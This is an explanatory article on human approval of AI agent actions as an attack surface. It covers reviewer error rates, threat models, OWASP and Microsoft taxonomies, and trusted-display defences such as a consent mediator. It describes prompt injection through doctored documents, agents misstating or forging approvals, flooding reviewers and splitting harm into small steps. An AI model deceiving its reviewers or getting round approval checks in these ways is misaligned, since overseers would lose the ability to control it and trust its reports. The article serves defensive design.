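# The human review channel as an attack surface for AI agent systems

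## How people review the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can send an email, edit a file, run a command or make a payment itself, whereas a chatbot only returns text for the user to act on. The agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a tool and fill in its arguments, such as the recipient, subject line and attachment of an email. Ordinary software reads the call and carries out the action, the agent reads the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete.

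Agents sometimes misread requests, lose track of earlier decisions or overreach by taking actions beyond what the user asked for. Outsiders can also steer them through prompt injection, which is planting instructions in content the agent reads. An agent receives its user's instructions, web pages, emails and documents all as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an order. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to send an auditor only summary totals but copies raw invoice data into the file after reading a doctored note from a vendor.

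Many agents pause and ask a person before they act. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 could do this. The reviewer is the person who approves, refuses or answers the agent's request. The review channel consists of all the messages, queues, screens, people and records between that request and the moment the reviewer's decision takes effect. The channel exists to catch bad actions, but an attacker or a misbehaving agent can misuse it.

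### One request, from proposal to record

Suppose an agent reconciles a company's supplier invoices and sends the totals to an outside auditor. It reads the invoices, writes a summary file and issues a tool call to email that file. The company's developers have marked the email tool as needing approval, so the software around the model holds the call back.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's toolkit, describes how a run pauses for review. When a tool call needs approval, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, then returns the pending items and a saved state. The developer's application collects an approval or rejection for each item and resumes the same run from that state. If review might take a while, the application can store the state and load it when the decision arrives.

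Whoever builds the application decides how the rest of the channel works. The reviewer is notified of a waiting request by chat message, email or dialog box. Where several agents share a few reviewers, the request joins a queue. The reviewer opens a screen with a description of the pending email and makes a choice, and the software that held the call then either sends the email or reports the refusal to the agent. The last part of the channel is the record. In advice on cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends logging both the decision and what happened on execution. It also recommends failing closed, so that the action does not go ahead if the review times out or no reviewer is available.

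In AG-UI's *Interrupts*, part of a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, the run ends when the agent pauses for a person's response, which goes into a new run. Whether or not a design ends the run at the pause, there is a delay between proposal and execution, and the software has to ensure that the action it executes is the one the reviewer saw. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification rather than control if the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks.

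### Approval prompts, finished work and escalation messages

The usual term for human review of AI agents is "human in the loop," which covers several different jobs, from approving a plan to investigating an incident. The type of job affects what a reviewer can realistically catch.

An approval prompt is a request for permission to take a specific action, such as sending the email to the auditor. The question is narrow, and the reviewer usually answers it in seconds. Some products vary the level of supervision with the stakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch actively on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

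Review of finished work happens after the agent has acted and covers more at once. The standard example is the pull request, a set of proposed code changes that colleagues read before anyone merges it into the shared codebase. The agent may have taken hundreds of steps to produce those changes, and the reviewer judges the result. This suits work that stays reversible until the merge, but it doesn't protect against actions that took effect along the way, such as sending an email.

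An agent uses an escalation message to hand a problem or a decision to a person. *Agent interrupts*, part of the documentation for Genkit, a toolkit for building AI applications, lists approval, missing data, expired credentials and questions for the user among the reasons to pause. Amazon's Bedrock Agents distinguish "user confirmation", a plain yes or no, from "return of control", which lets the person change the parameters or add context before anything runs. Unlike a yes-or-no prompt, an escalation message thus invites the reviewer to provide information, which may be sensitive.

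People seem to treat permission prompts and plans differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan gives the reader something to disagree with, but part of that gap may have nothing to do with how carefully people review, since most single commands are routine and a plan leaves more room for taste.

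### Design choices in runtime approval

Wang and colleagues use the term runtime approval for any mechanism that pauses an agent so a person can decide. They break its design into six choices, and the examples below come from their survey. Claude Code, Codex, Devin and Copilot CLI are coding agents, LangChain is a toolkit for building agents, and ChatGPT Actions connect ChatGPT to outside services. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach.

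| Choice | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A single command or call, a batch of actions, a plan, a file change, a wider permission | Devin presents a plan first and a pull request later |
| How finely | Per command, per tool, per plan, per session, or according to risk | Copilot CLI accepts one grant for a whole session |
| What triggers the request | Every action, a step outside the sandbox, high estimated risk, a match with a list of dangerous patterns, the user's own rules, low confidence on the agent's part | Codex asks when an action would cross the sandbox boundary |
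| Which answers are available | Allow or deny, allow and remember, edit before approving, approve with comments | LangChain lets the reviewer edit the action |
| How to reduce fatigue | Remembered approvals, sandboxing, risk screening, approval of whole plans, session-wide grants, no prompts at all | Claude Code offers "always allow" |
| How much the screen shows | A bare question, the raw command, the command with an explanation of its risk, a before-and-after comparison, a plan, a summary that expands | ChatGPT Actions show a bare question |

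The choices are linked. Most production systems ask about one command at a time, typically showing it as a single line of raw text that programmers can often judge but most other people cannot. The most informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, are used for less common kinds of request. Wang and colleagues note that a task like restructuring a program's login code can trigger dozens of single-command prompts, which leads to approval fatigue.

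Each way of reducing the number of prompts has a drawback. Clicking "always allow" creates a standing rule that approves a whole kind of action in advance, so the set of things the agent may do without asking grows with every click. Only two of the surveyed systems had any way to narrow that set. Sandboxing does better on this point, and the survey cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code, but it depends on someone drawing the boundary correctly.

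Wang and colleagues considered screening by risk the most promising approach but found no production system that used it, a finding that is now out of date. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode that automatically checks each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Approval prompts resume only in some cases, such as after three blocks in a row. People therefore see fewer prompts, and more of what they review is finished work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

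This development also weakens one of the survey's arguments. Wang and colleagues read the wide adoption of human approval as evidence that companies have found it more reliable than automated judgment. But adoption shows only that companies ship the feature, which they may do because approval prompts are cheap to build or shift responsibility to the user. The survey also relies on public documentation, so it could not count safeguards that companies don't disclose.

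### Measuring a reviewer's decisions

To test whether review works, researchers need requests whose correct answer they already know. They can then compute the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of harmless requests that they approve. A good reviewer has a low unsafe approval rate and a high legitimate approval rate.

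Neither the unsafe approval rate nor the legitimate approval rate means much alone. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect unsafe approval rate of 0%, but the legitimate approval rate is also 0%, which makes the agent useless. A reviewer who approves everything scores 100% on both, and one who tosses a coin scores near 50% on both. In all three cases the gap between the two rates is about zero, because the decisions don't depend on the content of the request.

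Hossain and colleagues report both rates for this reason. In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. One group of 20 saw a conventional approval prompt with a short description of the action. That group approved 66 of 120 harmful requests (an unsafe approval rate of 55.0%) and 110 of 120 harmless ones (a legitimate approval rate of 91.7%). The gap of nearly 37 points shows that the reviewers could partly tell the two kinds apart, but they still approved more than half of the harmful requests. The setting was artificial and the group small, so the 55% is more useful as a baseline for comparing screen designs than as an estimate for real workplaces.

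Accuracy alone would hide much of this, because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests. The conventional-prompt group decided correctly 68.3% of the time. If only one request in 100 were harmful and both approval rates stayed the same, accuracy would rise to about 91%, but a reviewer who approved everything unread would score 99%. The 97% approval figure from Claude Code pools harmful and harmless requests, so readers cannot calculate either rate from it.

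The two rates also leave out the burden on reviewers and what happens after a mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring time, cognitive load, the quality of interventions and the outcome of recovery, rather than just checking that an approval button exists.

### What oversight work consists of

Supervising an agent involves more than answering its prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. All of them used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily.

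Developers did much of the work before the agent acted. They wrote standing instructions, restricted what the agent could touch and listed things it must never delete. The researchers call this a priori control. Some developers put a lot of time into it, while others kept the default settings. In the next stage, co-planning, the developer and agent drafted a plan together and split the task into small pieces that the developer could test separately. Several developers found it hard to know how much detail the agent needed.

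Developers rarely monitored agents in real time. The tasks were mostly small and quick, and developers tended to notice trouble through indirect signs such as an unusually long run. They discussed reviewing the finished output more than any other form of oversight. They found it tiring to read code they had not written, and they had to reread it after each fix by the agent. How closely they read depended on the stakes. One developer working on a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to give the agent free rein on prototypes.

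To keep up, developers relied on shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as a faithful picture of what it had actually done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard reliance on plans and change summaries as a necessary adaptation to having too much material to review, which is a convincing explanation of why people use them. But the agent writes these itself, so a reviewer who relies on them is checking the agent's work against its own account. One participant estimated that the agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, while still sounding confident. Tests are a more independent check, provided someone has reviewed them.

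The study is exploratory. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and the division into forms of work partly reflects the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run. The finding on monitoring may also be out of date, since developers now leave agents running for hours on large tasks.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.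 For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use. The high-risk examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. Article 14 would apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to one that tidies a private calendar.

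Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. High-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Article 14 does not require approval prompts or cap the unsafe approval rate. Harmonised technical standards may eventually add such detail, but by October 2026 only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

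## Who could misuse the review channel, and for what

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify who might try to defeat it. Security engineers work that out with a threat model, which describes what a system must protect, who might attack it and what each attacker can reach. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to AI agents from a nonprofit software security foundation, borrows four questions for building one: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. For human review, much depends on the trust boundary, the line between the components an attacker might control and those that must keep working correctly even then.

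### What needs protecting

The most obvious asset is the correctness of the reviewer's decision. A decision is correct if the reviewer would still make it knowing all the relevant facts, and if the software then does exactly what the reviewer decided. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) lists the integrity of this decision as an asset alongside the user's machine and data.

Even harmless requests use up some of the reviewer's attention, so an attacker who can generate requests can weaken review without deceiving anyone. Flooding the queue also delays harmless work, which may push an organisation to loosen its rules.

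Review items often contain confidential data because the reviewer needs it to judge the request. To check an email to an auditor, for example, the reviewer has to see the attachment, and copies may remain in notifications, queues and logs. The approval rules are sensitive too. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of simulated attacks by the company's AI Red Team, lists the logic that triggers human review among the internal details that agents sometimes reveal and attackers can use.

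The last asset is the reviewer's authority, the power to permit an action that the agent may not take alone. Anyone who can answer in the reviewer's place gains this power without having to persuade the reviewer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts a case from a separate red-team study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent double-checked before a destructive reset but got both confirmations from the outsider who had requested it.

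Protecting one asset does not protect the others. For example, a reviewer may correctly refuse to send a file but still have seen customer records meant only for another department.

### Four possible adversaries

An outsider can use prompt injection without an account or any contact with the reviewer, as with the vendor's note in the invoice example. The injected text may influence which actions the agent proposes, how it describes them and how often it asks. An agent with long-term memory may also store an injected instruction and follow it in later sessions. Microsoft found that prompt injection through outside content remained the most reliable way into an agent system. Hossain and colleagues assume that an outsider cannot change the user's policy, the record of events or the gate that releases actions. That list should also include the account or device the reviewer uses to answer.

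A compromised or malicious tool can steer an agent without any change to the agent's code, because the agent reads a plain-language description of each tool and whatever the tool returns. Agents often use tools that other companies built, many of them connected through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OWASP cites an incident in which Amazon unknowingly published an update to its Q coding agent that contained a planted destructive instruction. The instruction failed to run as intended.

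A compromised tool might also do something other than what the agent asked. Even an accurate display of the agent's call would then mislead the reviewer about the result. A tool should therefore not control the approval screen, the credentials for other services or the only record of what happened. Microsoft recommends verifying where each tool came from, pinning its version and monitoring its description for changes.

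An agent may also pursue something other than its task without an attacker's help. OWASP's entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviours covers agents that take harmful or disallowed actions because of how they reason about a goal. Such an agent would have more influence over review than most outsiders, since it chooses which action to propose, how to word the request and when to send it, and can try again after a refusal.

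Kodathala and colleagues spell out what such an agent can reach: its own memory and context, its tools and their output, the machine it runs on, any credentials on that machine, and every surface it can read or write, including its chat with the user. An approval is independent of the agent only if the agent cannot do any of the following from those positions:

- read or reconstruct a valid approval
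- forge an approval
- answer the request itself
- alter the trusted part of the display
- use an approval for a different action
- use the same approval twice, or in another session

A login key on the agent's own machine fails this test, although the same key would count as a second factor for a person logging in.

Kodathala et al. and Weng both assume that the agent is fully hostile. The same defences then apply whether the hostility comes from prompt injection, a bad tool or the agent's own goals, but the reviewer can't rely on anything the agent says, including explanations that are true and useful.

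A dishonest or coerced reviewer already has the authority that the other adversaries want. They can approve harmful actions, copy data out of review items or tell an outsider which actions avoid review. Displaying requests more clearly does not help, because the reviewer understands the request and approves it anyway. Reviewers must not be able to edit the record, approve their own requests or act as both approvers where a rule requires two.

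OWASP recommends keeping tamper-proof logs, analyzing patterns in reviewers' decisions, and flagging high-risk requests that are denied and later approved under suspicious conditions. These measures mostly catch misconduct after it happens. Requiring a second, independent approver can prevent it but takes more reviewer time. Good records are also uncommon. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents, and concluded that none produced an approval record a third party could verify. Even a perfect record would not show whether a reviewer was coerced or dishonest, because the approval is valid in both cases.

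### Trust assumptions in three defence designs

Three defence papers from 2026 place the trust boundary differently. Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up, a gateway on a separate machine that holds each action until the reviewer approves it on a phone. Weng's Consent-Integrity Mediator is a program that observes the agent's real actions and describes them to the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues' Cumulative Consent Ledger shows the reviewer how earlier steps led to the pending action.

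| | Agent Step-Up | Consent-Integrity Mediator | Cumulative Consent Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary controls | The agent, its machine and every channel it can reach | The agent, including all text it writes to the screen | Content the agent reads, such as documents, emails and tool responses |
| Trusted components | The gateway, the reviewer's phone and the signing key on it | The mediator, the interception of actions, and the path to and from the reviewer | The user's policy, the event recorder and the execution gate |
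| Out of scope or without a guarantee | Knowing approval of a harmful action, leaks through permitted reads, actions that avoid the gateway, a compromised phone | Whether people understand the display, covert leaks, escapes from the sandbox | Unfamiliar tools, side effects the recorder does not observe, ambiguous policies |
| Evidence about reviewers | Simulated people and language models | None | 80 volunteers |

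All three designs need a component outside the agent that intercepts every consequential action. If the agent can reach the mail server by another route, it can bypass even a good approval screen. Weng specifies this interception and a display path that the agent cannot tamper with, but the prototype implements neither. Its results are evidence of how well software can analyse and describe an action, but they don't show that a real product could stop a hostile agent from tampering with the screen. Weng expects the display path to be weakest in a text terminal on a shared machine and strongest on a separate device.

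Even with a separate device for approvals, the reviewer has to trust what they are shown. In Agent Step-Up, the phone signs a code that stands for the exact action, but the signing component does not display the action, so the reviewer relies on the approval page. Kodathala and colleagues can therefore prove that a particular phone signed a particular approval, but they must assume that nobody tampered with the page to conclude that the phone's owner saw the right action.

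Hossain and colleagues assume a weaker adversary, who controls what the agent reads but not necessarily the agent itself. Their recorder captures the calls the agent issues, not the agent's account of them, so the design might also work against a hostile agent that could not tamper with the recorder, though they did not set out to show this. They count an attack as successful only if a forbidden action takes effect, so a request that only exposes confidential data to the wrong reviewer would not count.

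The designs also have to handle actions that the trusted software cannot interpret. Hossain and colleagues keep "unknown" separate from "violation", and in the version they tested the gate blocks both. Weng's mediator labels such actions uninspectable and sends them to the reviewer. This is a sensible default for correctness but can take up a lot of the reviewer's attention. The prototype gave that label to 87% of 28,798 ordinary commands.

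None of these designs guarantees that people understand a truthful display. Weng leaves that question out of scope and compares the mediator to a hardware wallet, which shows the details of a cryptocurrency payment accurately whether or not the owner understands them. Kodathala and colleagues say their simulated approvers are not evidence about people. Hossain and colleagues did test people, and the result suggests that accuracy is not enough. Volunteers who saw the user's original instructions and a complete event log still approved 39 of 120 harmful requests.

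None of the three designs stops a reviewer who knowingly approves something harmful, and none aims to keep confidential data out of review items, so those two threats need other defences. Developers also disagree about what belongs in a threat model. Weng reports that when researchers told vendors that a hijacked agent could forge its own approval dialog, the vendors classed the problem as outside their current threat models. That position is hard to defend if a vendor also presents the dialog as a safeguard against prompt injection.

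### How OWASP and Microsoft classify these failures

Version 1.1 of OWASP's catalogue, from December 2025, lists 17 threats and groups two of them under human involvement. T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop, covers attacks that exploit the limits of human attention or compromise the interface people use to intervene. T15, Human Manipulation, covers attacks that exploit a user's trust in an agent. In one of OWASP's examples, a compromised assistant replaces a vendor's bank details and the user then makes the transfer.

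Distinguishing overload from manipulation is useful because they need different defences. Sending fewer requests relieves an overloaded reviewer but doesn't prevent manipulation, because one convincing request is enough. A team that read only the catalogue's two human entries would miss other threats to the review channel. T8 covers actions that nobody can trace because the logs are inadequate, and T16 includes ways around consent in the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other.

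OWASP also has a shorter list, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, developed with more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). Its ninth entry, ASI09, is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as using people's excessive trust in agents to manipulate those people or extract sensitive information. The list has no separate entry for reviewer overload.

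Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, an article from a company that sells login and authorisation software, highlights another part of OWASP's account, in which the agent influences a person who then performs the final, audited action. The log shows an ordinary human decision, so an investigator may never look at the agent. OWASP has since published *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (November 2026), but this is a handbook for building and defending agents.

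Microsoft's taxonomy has one broad category for failures of human review, human-in-the-loop bypass. The first version, from April 2025, treated it as an existing type of failure that agents make worse. Version 2.0, from June 2026, adds seven categories, none of them specifically about reviewers. It also draws on 12 months of tests against deployed systems, in which testers exploited human-in-the-loop bypass more consistently than any other failure. They wore reviewers down, took advantage of agents that asked for approval inconsistently, and spread harm across steps that each looked too minor to review.

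Reviewer error is therefore only part of the problem. In several of Microsoft's tests, an outside input led to serious harm with no human involvement after someone had started the agent. Training reviewers or giving them a clearer screen doesn't help when no one asks them to review the action. Microsoft's announcement gives no counts, and a red team's job is to find weaknesses, so the finding is better evidence of how often bypass is possible than of how often real attackers manage it.

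OWASP and Microsoft suggest similar remedies for reviewer overload. OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals and limiting how often agents can request approval, and Microsoft recommends scaling approval requirements to how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. They differ on explanations: OWASP recommends AI-assisted summaries to help reviewers decide faster, but Microsoft says summaries should come from the tool calls and not from the agent's description. Microsoft's approach is safer because a hijacked agent that writes the summary controls much of what the reviewer knows. A team could follow both recommendations by having separate software summarize the tool calls.

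### Failures and the properties that prevent them

Most of the properties in the table below come from a list of seven by Kodathala and colleagues. Fixed rules for when to ask come from Microsoft, and the view of earlier steps comes from Hossain and colleagues. Limited disclosure and separation of duties are long-standing principles of access control. Some properties reduce a risk without removing it. Agent Step-Up limits requests, but flooding still succeeded against it 45% to 60% of the time in simulations by Kodathala and colleagues.

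| Part of the channel | Failure | Property that prevents or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risky action runs without a request | Complete mediation: every consequential action passes a checkpoint, and fixed rules determine when to ask |
| Messages | An escalation message misleads the reviewer or asks for secrets | Verified origin: the reviewer can tell who sent the message and which words are the agent's own |
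| Queue | A flood of requests exhausts reviewers | Flood resistance: limits on request rates and pending items, merging of duplicates, and lockouts after repeated refusals |
| Screen | The description does not match the action | Trusted rendering: software outside the agent's reach builds the display from the action itself |
| View of earlier steps | A harmless-looking action completes a forbidden workflow | Cumulative review: the display connects the action to earlier steps and to the user's restrictions |
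| Reviewer's understanding | The reviewer misreads an accurate display | No technical guarantee: designers have to test displays with people |
| Reply path | The agent or an outsider answers for the reviewer | Agent independence: the agent cannot read, forge or supply an approval |
| Execution | A different action runs, or one approval works twice | Binding and single use: an approval is valid once, for the exact action reviewed, and expires |
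| Standing rules | A permission covers more than the reviewer intended | Scope integrity: explicit limits on the details that may vary, the number of uses and the duration |
| Data in review items | Confidential material reaches the wrong person | Limited disclosure: each reviewer sees only the data that the decision requires and their role permits |
| Reviewer's honesty | A dishonest or coerced reviewer approves a harmful action | Separation of duties: high-stakes actions need a second, independent approver |
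| Record | Nobody can establish who approved what | Non-repudiation: a third party can verify a signed record of each approval |

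## Showing the reviewer the real action

An agent's narration may differ from what the agent is about to do, so a reviewer who reads only the narration may miss the real action. An honest invoice agent would write that it is sending the summary to the auditor, but a hijacked one could write the same thing even if it was about to send something else. If an attacker controls the narration and can imitate an honest agent, the text is equally likely in both cases, so it gives the reviewer no reason to revise their estimate of the risk.

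Weng ran a simulated approver that trusted the narration, and it approved all 22 malicious requests in a small test set. The attacker wrote the narration, so this result follows from the setup. It illustrates the argument but does not show how often real agents mislead people. Kodathala and colleagues cite practitioner reports of agents that misstated pending actions to their approvers. They also point out that moving the prompt to the reviewer's phone does not help if the agent still writes the text, because an agent that can no longer press the button can still mislead the reviewer about what the button will do.

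The agent's narration is still useful because it can give the reason for an action, which a list of recipients does not show. Reviewers can treat it as a claim to check if they have something to check it against. Many products already show the raw command, so Weng's description of approval dialogs as the agent's own summaries does not fit all of them. But most people cannot read such commands, and even a programmer cannot judge one that runs a script they have not seen.

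Trusted rendering addresses both problems by building the display from the pending action itself. The idea comes from digital signatures and online banking, where engineers faced a similar problem.

### "What you see is what you sign"

A digital signature is a code computed from a document's bits and the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the bits have not changed since signing. But the signer reads an on-screen page that other software produced from those bits. *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* (Kain, Smith and Asokan, 2002) described how the visible content of a signed document could change while its signature stayed valid.

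The missing property is usually called "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the security company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its chief technology officer, Torben Pedersen, coined the term in 1998.

Taken literally, the slogan is wrong, as Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*. Nobody ever sees the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them. The authors therefore ask for two things. The display and the signing device must receive exactly the same bits, and what the signer sees must mean the same as what anyone who later verifies the signature sees. If F_S is the process that turns a document into a page on the signer's side and F_V is the process on the verifier's side, the second requirement is

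F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where ≡ stands for "has the same meaning as". It must hold at any later time and on any computer. The two pages need not look identical, just as a blurry fax of an order is still a valid order if the recipient can read all of it.

With an AI agent, the software that executes the action plays the verifier's role. The reviewer's screen displays an email and the mail server delivers it, but both must start from the same recipients and attachment.

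EU law on electronic signatures includes part of this idea. Under *Annex II: Requirements for Qualified Electronic Signature Creation Devices*, a device must not alter the data or prevent the signer from seeing it before signing, but the device does not have to display the data itself.

### Trusted displays in banking and hardware wallets

Malicious software on a bank customer's computer can change the payment that the bank receives while making it still look right to the customer. Better passwords don't fix this, because the real customer has logged in and does intend to pay someone.

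Researchers at IBM's Zurich laboratory responded with a separate display, the Zone Trusted Information Channel (ZTIC). Baentsch, Buhler and colleagues describe a USB device about the size of a memory stick, with a small screen and buttons for OK and Cancel. It works as follows:

1. The device opens an encrypted connection to the bank's server, and all traffic between the customer's browser and the bank passes through it.
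2. It scans that traffic for sensitive operations such as money transfers, and lets everything else through without asking.
3. When it finds a sensitive operation, it holds the operation back, extracts the crucial details and shows them on its own screen.
4. The operation proceeds only if the customer presses OK.

The customer's computer still carries the data, but it cannot read the encrypted connection or display anything on the device's screen. The device therefore shows the customer the same data that the bank's server receives. UBS was the first bank to give the device to customers, as Finextra reported in *UBS rolls out IBM ZTIC security hardware to online customers*.

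Security engineers call this kind of connection a *trusted path*. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a mechanism through which a user communicates directly with a system's security functions. Only the user or those functions can activate it, and untrusted software cannot imitate it. An ordinary dialog box in an agent's chat window does not meet this definition if the agent can produce a box that looks the same.

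Hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys and sign payments, take the same approach. The device shows the payment on its own screen, which the manufacturer Ledger says an attacker cannot tamper with. Both the bank's device and the wallet handle a narrow set of operations in known formats, so it is fairly easy to decide what to show.

### An email to the auditor

Some agent actions are almost as simple as a bank transfer. Suppose the invoice agent asks for permission to email its August report, and its narration mentions only the auditor. The actual tool call also copies the finance manager and the accounts team's mailing list. A gateway between the agent and the mail server holds the call, reads its fields and draws this display:

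| Field | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Send one email |
| To | The auditor (outside the company) |
| Copied to | The finance manager; two accounts assistants, through the team's mailing list |
| Attachment | August invoice summary |
| Agent's explanation, not verified | "Sending the August report to the auditor" |

Nothing is wrong with this email. The company normally copies its finance staff on audit correspondence, and the agent left them out of its description. The reviewer can approve the email knowing that four people will receive the report, or ask the agent to remove the mailing list from the recipients.

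The layout follows a rule that Kodathala and colleagues set for approval cards. Trusted code computes every element from the action, except for one region labeled as the agent's own explanation. Different actions must also produce different cards. A card that shortened the recipients to "the auditor and others" would break this requirement, because emails to different groups would look the same. A card that showed only the auditor and the attachment would break it too, even though everything on it was true. Kodathala and colleagues tested trusted cards with language models in place of human reviewers and found that the cards raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%.

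Even in this example, the reviewer needs a little more than the tool call. The call contains only the mailing list's address, so the gateway has to look up the members in the company's directory. The reviewer then depends on the directory being correct and on the agent being unable to edit it.

### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng applies WYSIWYS and the trusted path to agents under the name Consent Integrity. The mediator intercepts each consequential action A and shows the reviewer a description, R(A). Consent Integrity holds if every such action meets four conditions:

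1. Truthful rendering: the mediator computes R(A) from A itself and not from anything the agent wrote about it.
2. Faithfulness: R(A) includes every security-relevant fact about A. These facts cover where data will go, whether the action runs downloaded code, reads passwords or keys, destroys data for good, gains extra privileges, or writes outside the agent's workspace.
3. Trusted path: R(A) reaches the reviewer, and the answer comes back, over a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover up or answer itself.
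4. Binding: consent to R(A) permits A and no other action.

A display can meet some conditions and fail others. If the gateway left the attachment off the email card, the card would be truthful but not faithful. A complete card in a chat window where the agent could type the reply would be faithful but would lack a trusted path.

Weng names two differences from earlier systems. The first is that the component that writes the description is the adversary. This seems less new than Weng suggests, because an infected computer in online banking also controls what the customer sees. The second, more important difference is that a person can understand a payment after light decoding, but a coding agent often acts through operating-system commands, whose effects may depend on scripts, downloaded files or earlier steps. The mediator has to work out what such a command will do without asking the agent.

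No analyser can do this for every command, so no mediator can fully meet the second condition. Weng therefore defines a weaker guarantee that depends on the mediator's analyser and leaves the other three conditions unchanged. The mediator must show every security-relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract, and if the analyser cannot classify an action, the mediator must mark that action as uninspectable or high-risk. The aim is to prevent silent approval bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs although the mediator neither showed the relevant fact nor flagged the action. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a study of how approvals can differ from the actions that follow, summarises the guarantee in similar terms.

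The weaker guarantee allows for actions the analyser cannot interpret, but it has two weaknesses. It depends on the analyser detecting when its analysis is unreliable, since a confident mistake produces a clean display and no flag. It also doesn't ensure that the display is useful. A mediator that marked every action as uninspectable would never let a harmful one through silently, but it would give the reviewer no information about what the actions do.

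### Testing the prototype

Weng's prototype, the Consent-Integrity Mediator, is about 500 lines of Python. It first undoes any encoding that hides what a command does. If the command runs a local script, the prototype also reads the script. It tracks where files came from so it can warn the reviewer when an ordinary-looking command would run something downloaded from the internet. Each command then passes without a prompt, triggers a prompt that names a specific danger, or triggers a prompt that labels the command uninspectable.

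In the small test set, the prototype explained or flagged all 22 malicious cases and let all 10 harmless workflows through. Weng warns against relying on these figures because the same person wrote both the analyser and the test cases. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on its own test set while missing common abuses.

Two public catalogues provide a tougher test. GTFOBins collects ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The tldr-pages project collects 28,798 examples of normal use from 6,503 tools. The table shows the share of commands with each result. Weng gives the percentages for silent passes and uninspectable normal commands, and the others follow from Weng's figures.

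| Result | Catalogued abuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |

The prototype flagged 90.0% of the abuses but also prompted on 95.9% of the normal commands, so a prompt gives almost no information about whether a command is an abuse. If one command in 100 were an abuse and both catalogues matched real use, about one prompt in 100 would concern an abuse, the same share as with no filter. Among prompts that name a specific danger, the share would be about one in 30. Some normal commands also deserve a prompt, because deleting files is risky even when the user wants it.

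Real use would differ from either catalogue. Developers and agents repeat a few common commands, while tldr-pages covers thousands of tools that most people rarely touch, so the 87.0% figure probably overstates how often a typical agent would encounter the uninspectable label. The 10.0% figure is a share of catalogue entries, not the chance that an attack succeeds, since attackers would choose the entries that work.

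The study has one author. No people took part, so it measures what the analyser flags and not what reviewers do with the result. Weng also tested a stand-in for a hostile agent instead of a commercial product. Most importantly, the results depend on the trusted path and total mediation (the interception of every consequential action), and the prototype implements neither.

### The trusted-tool trade-off

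Both error rates depend heavily on one setting, a list of tools that the prototype trusts. A command can pass without a prompt only if its tool is on the list and the analyser finds nothing dangerous. If the tool is not on the list, the prototype labels the command uninspectable. This rule alone accounts for 83.4% of the normal commands, which is nearly all of the normal commands labelled uninspectable. Every abuse that passed without a prompt used a trusted tool.

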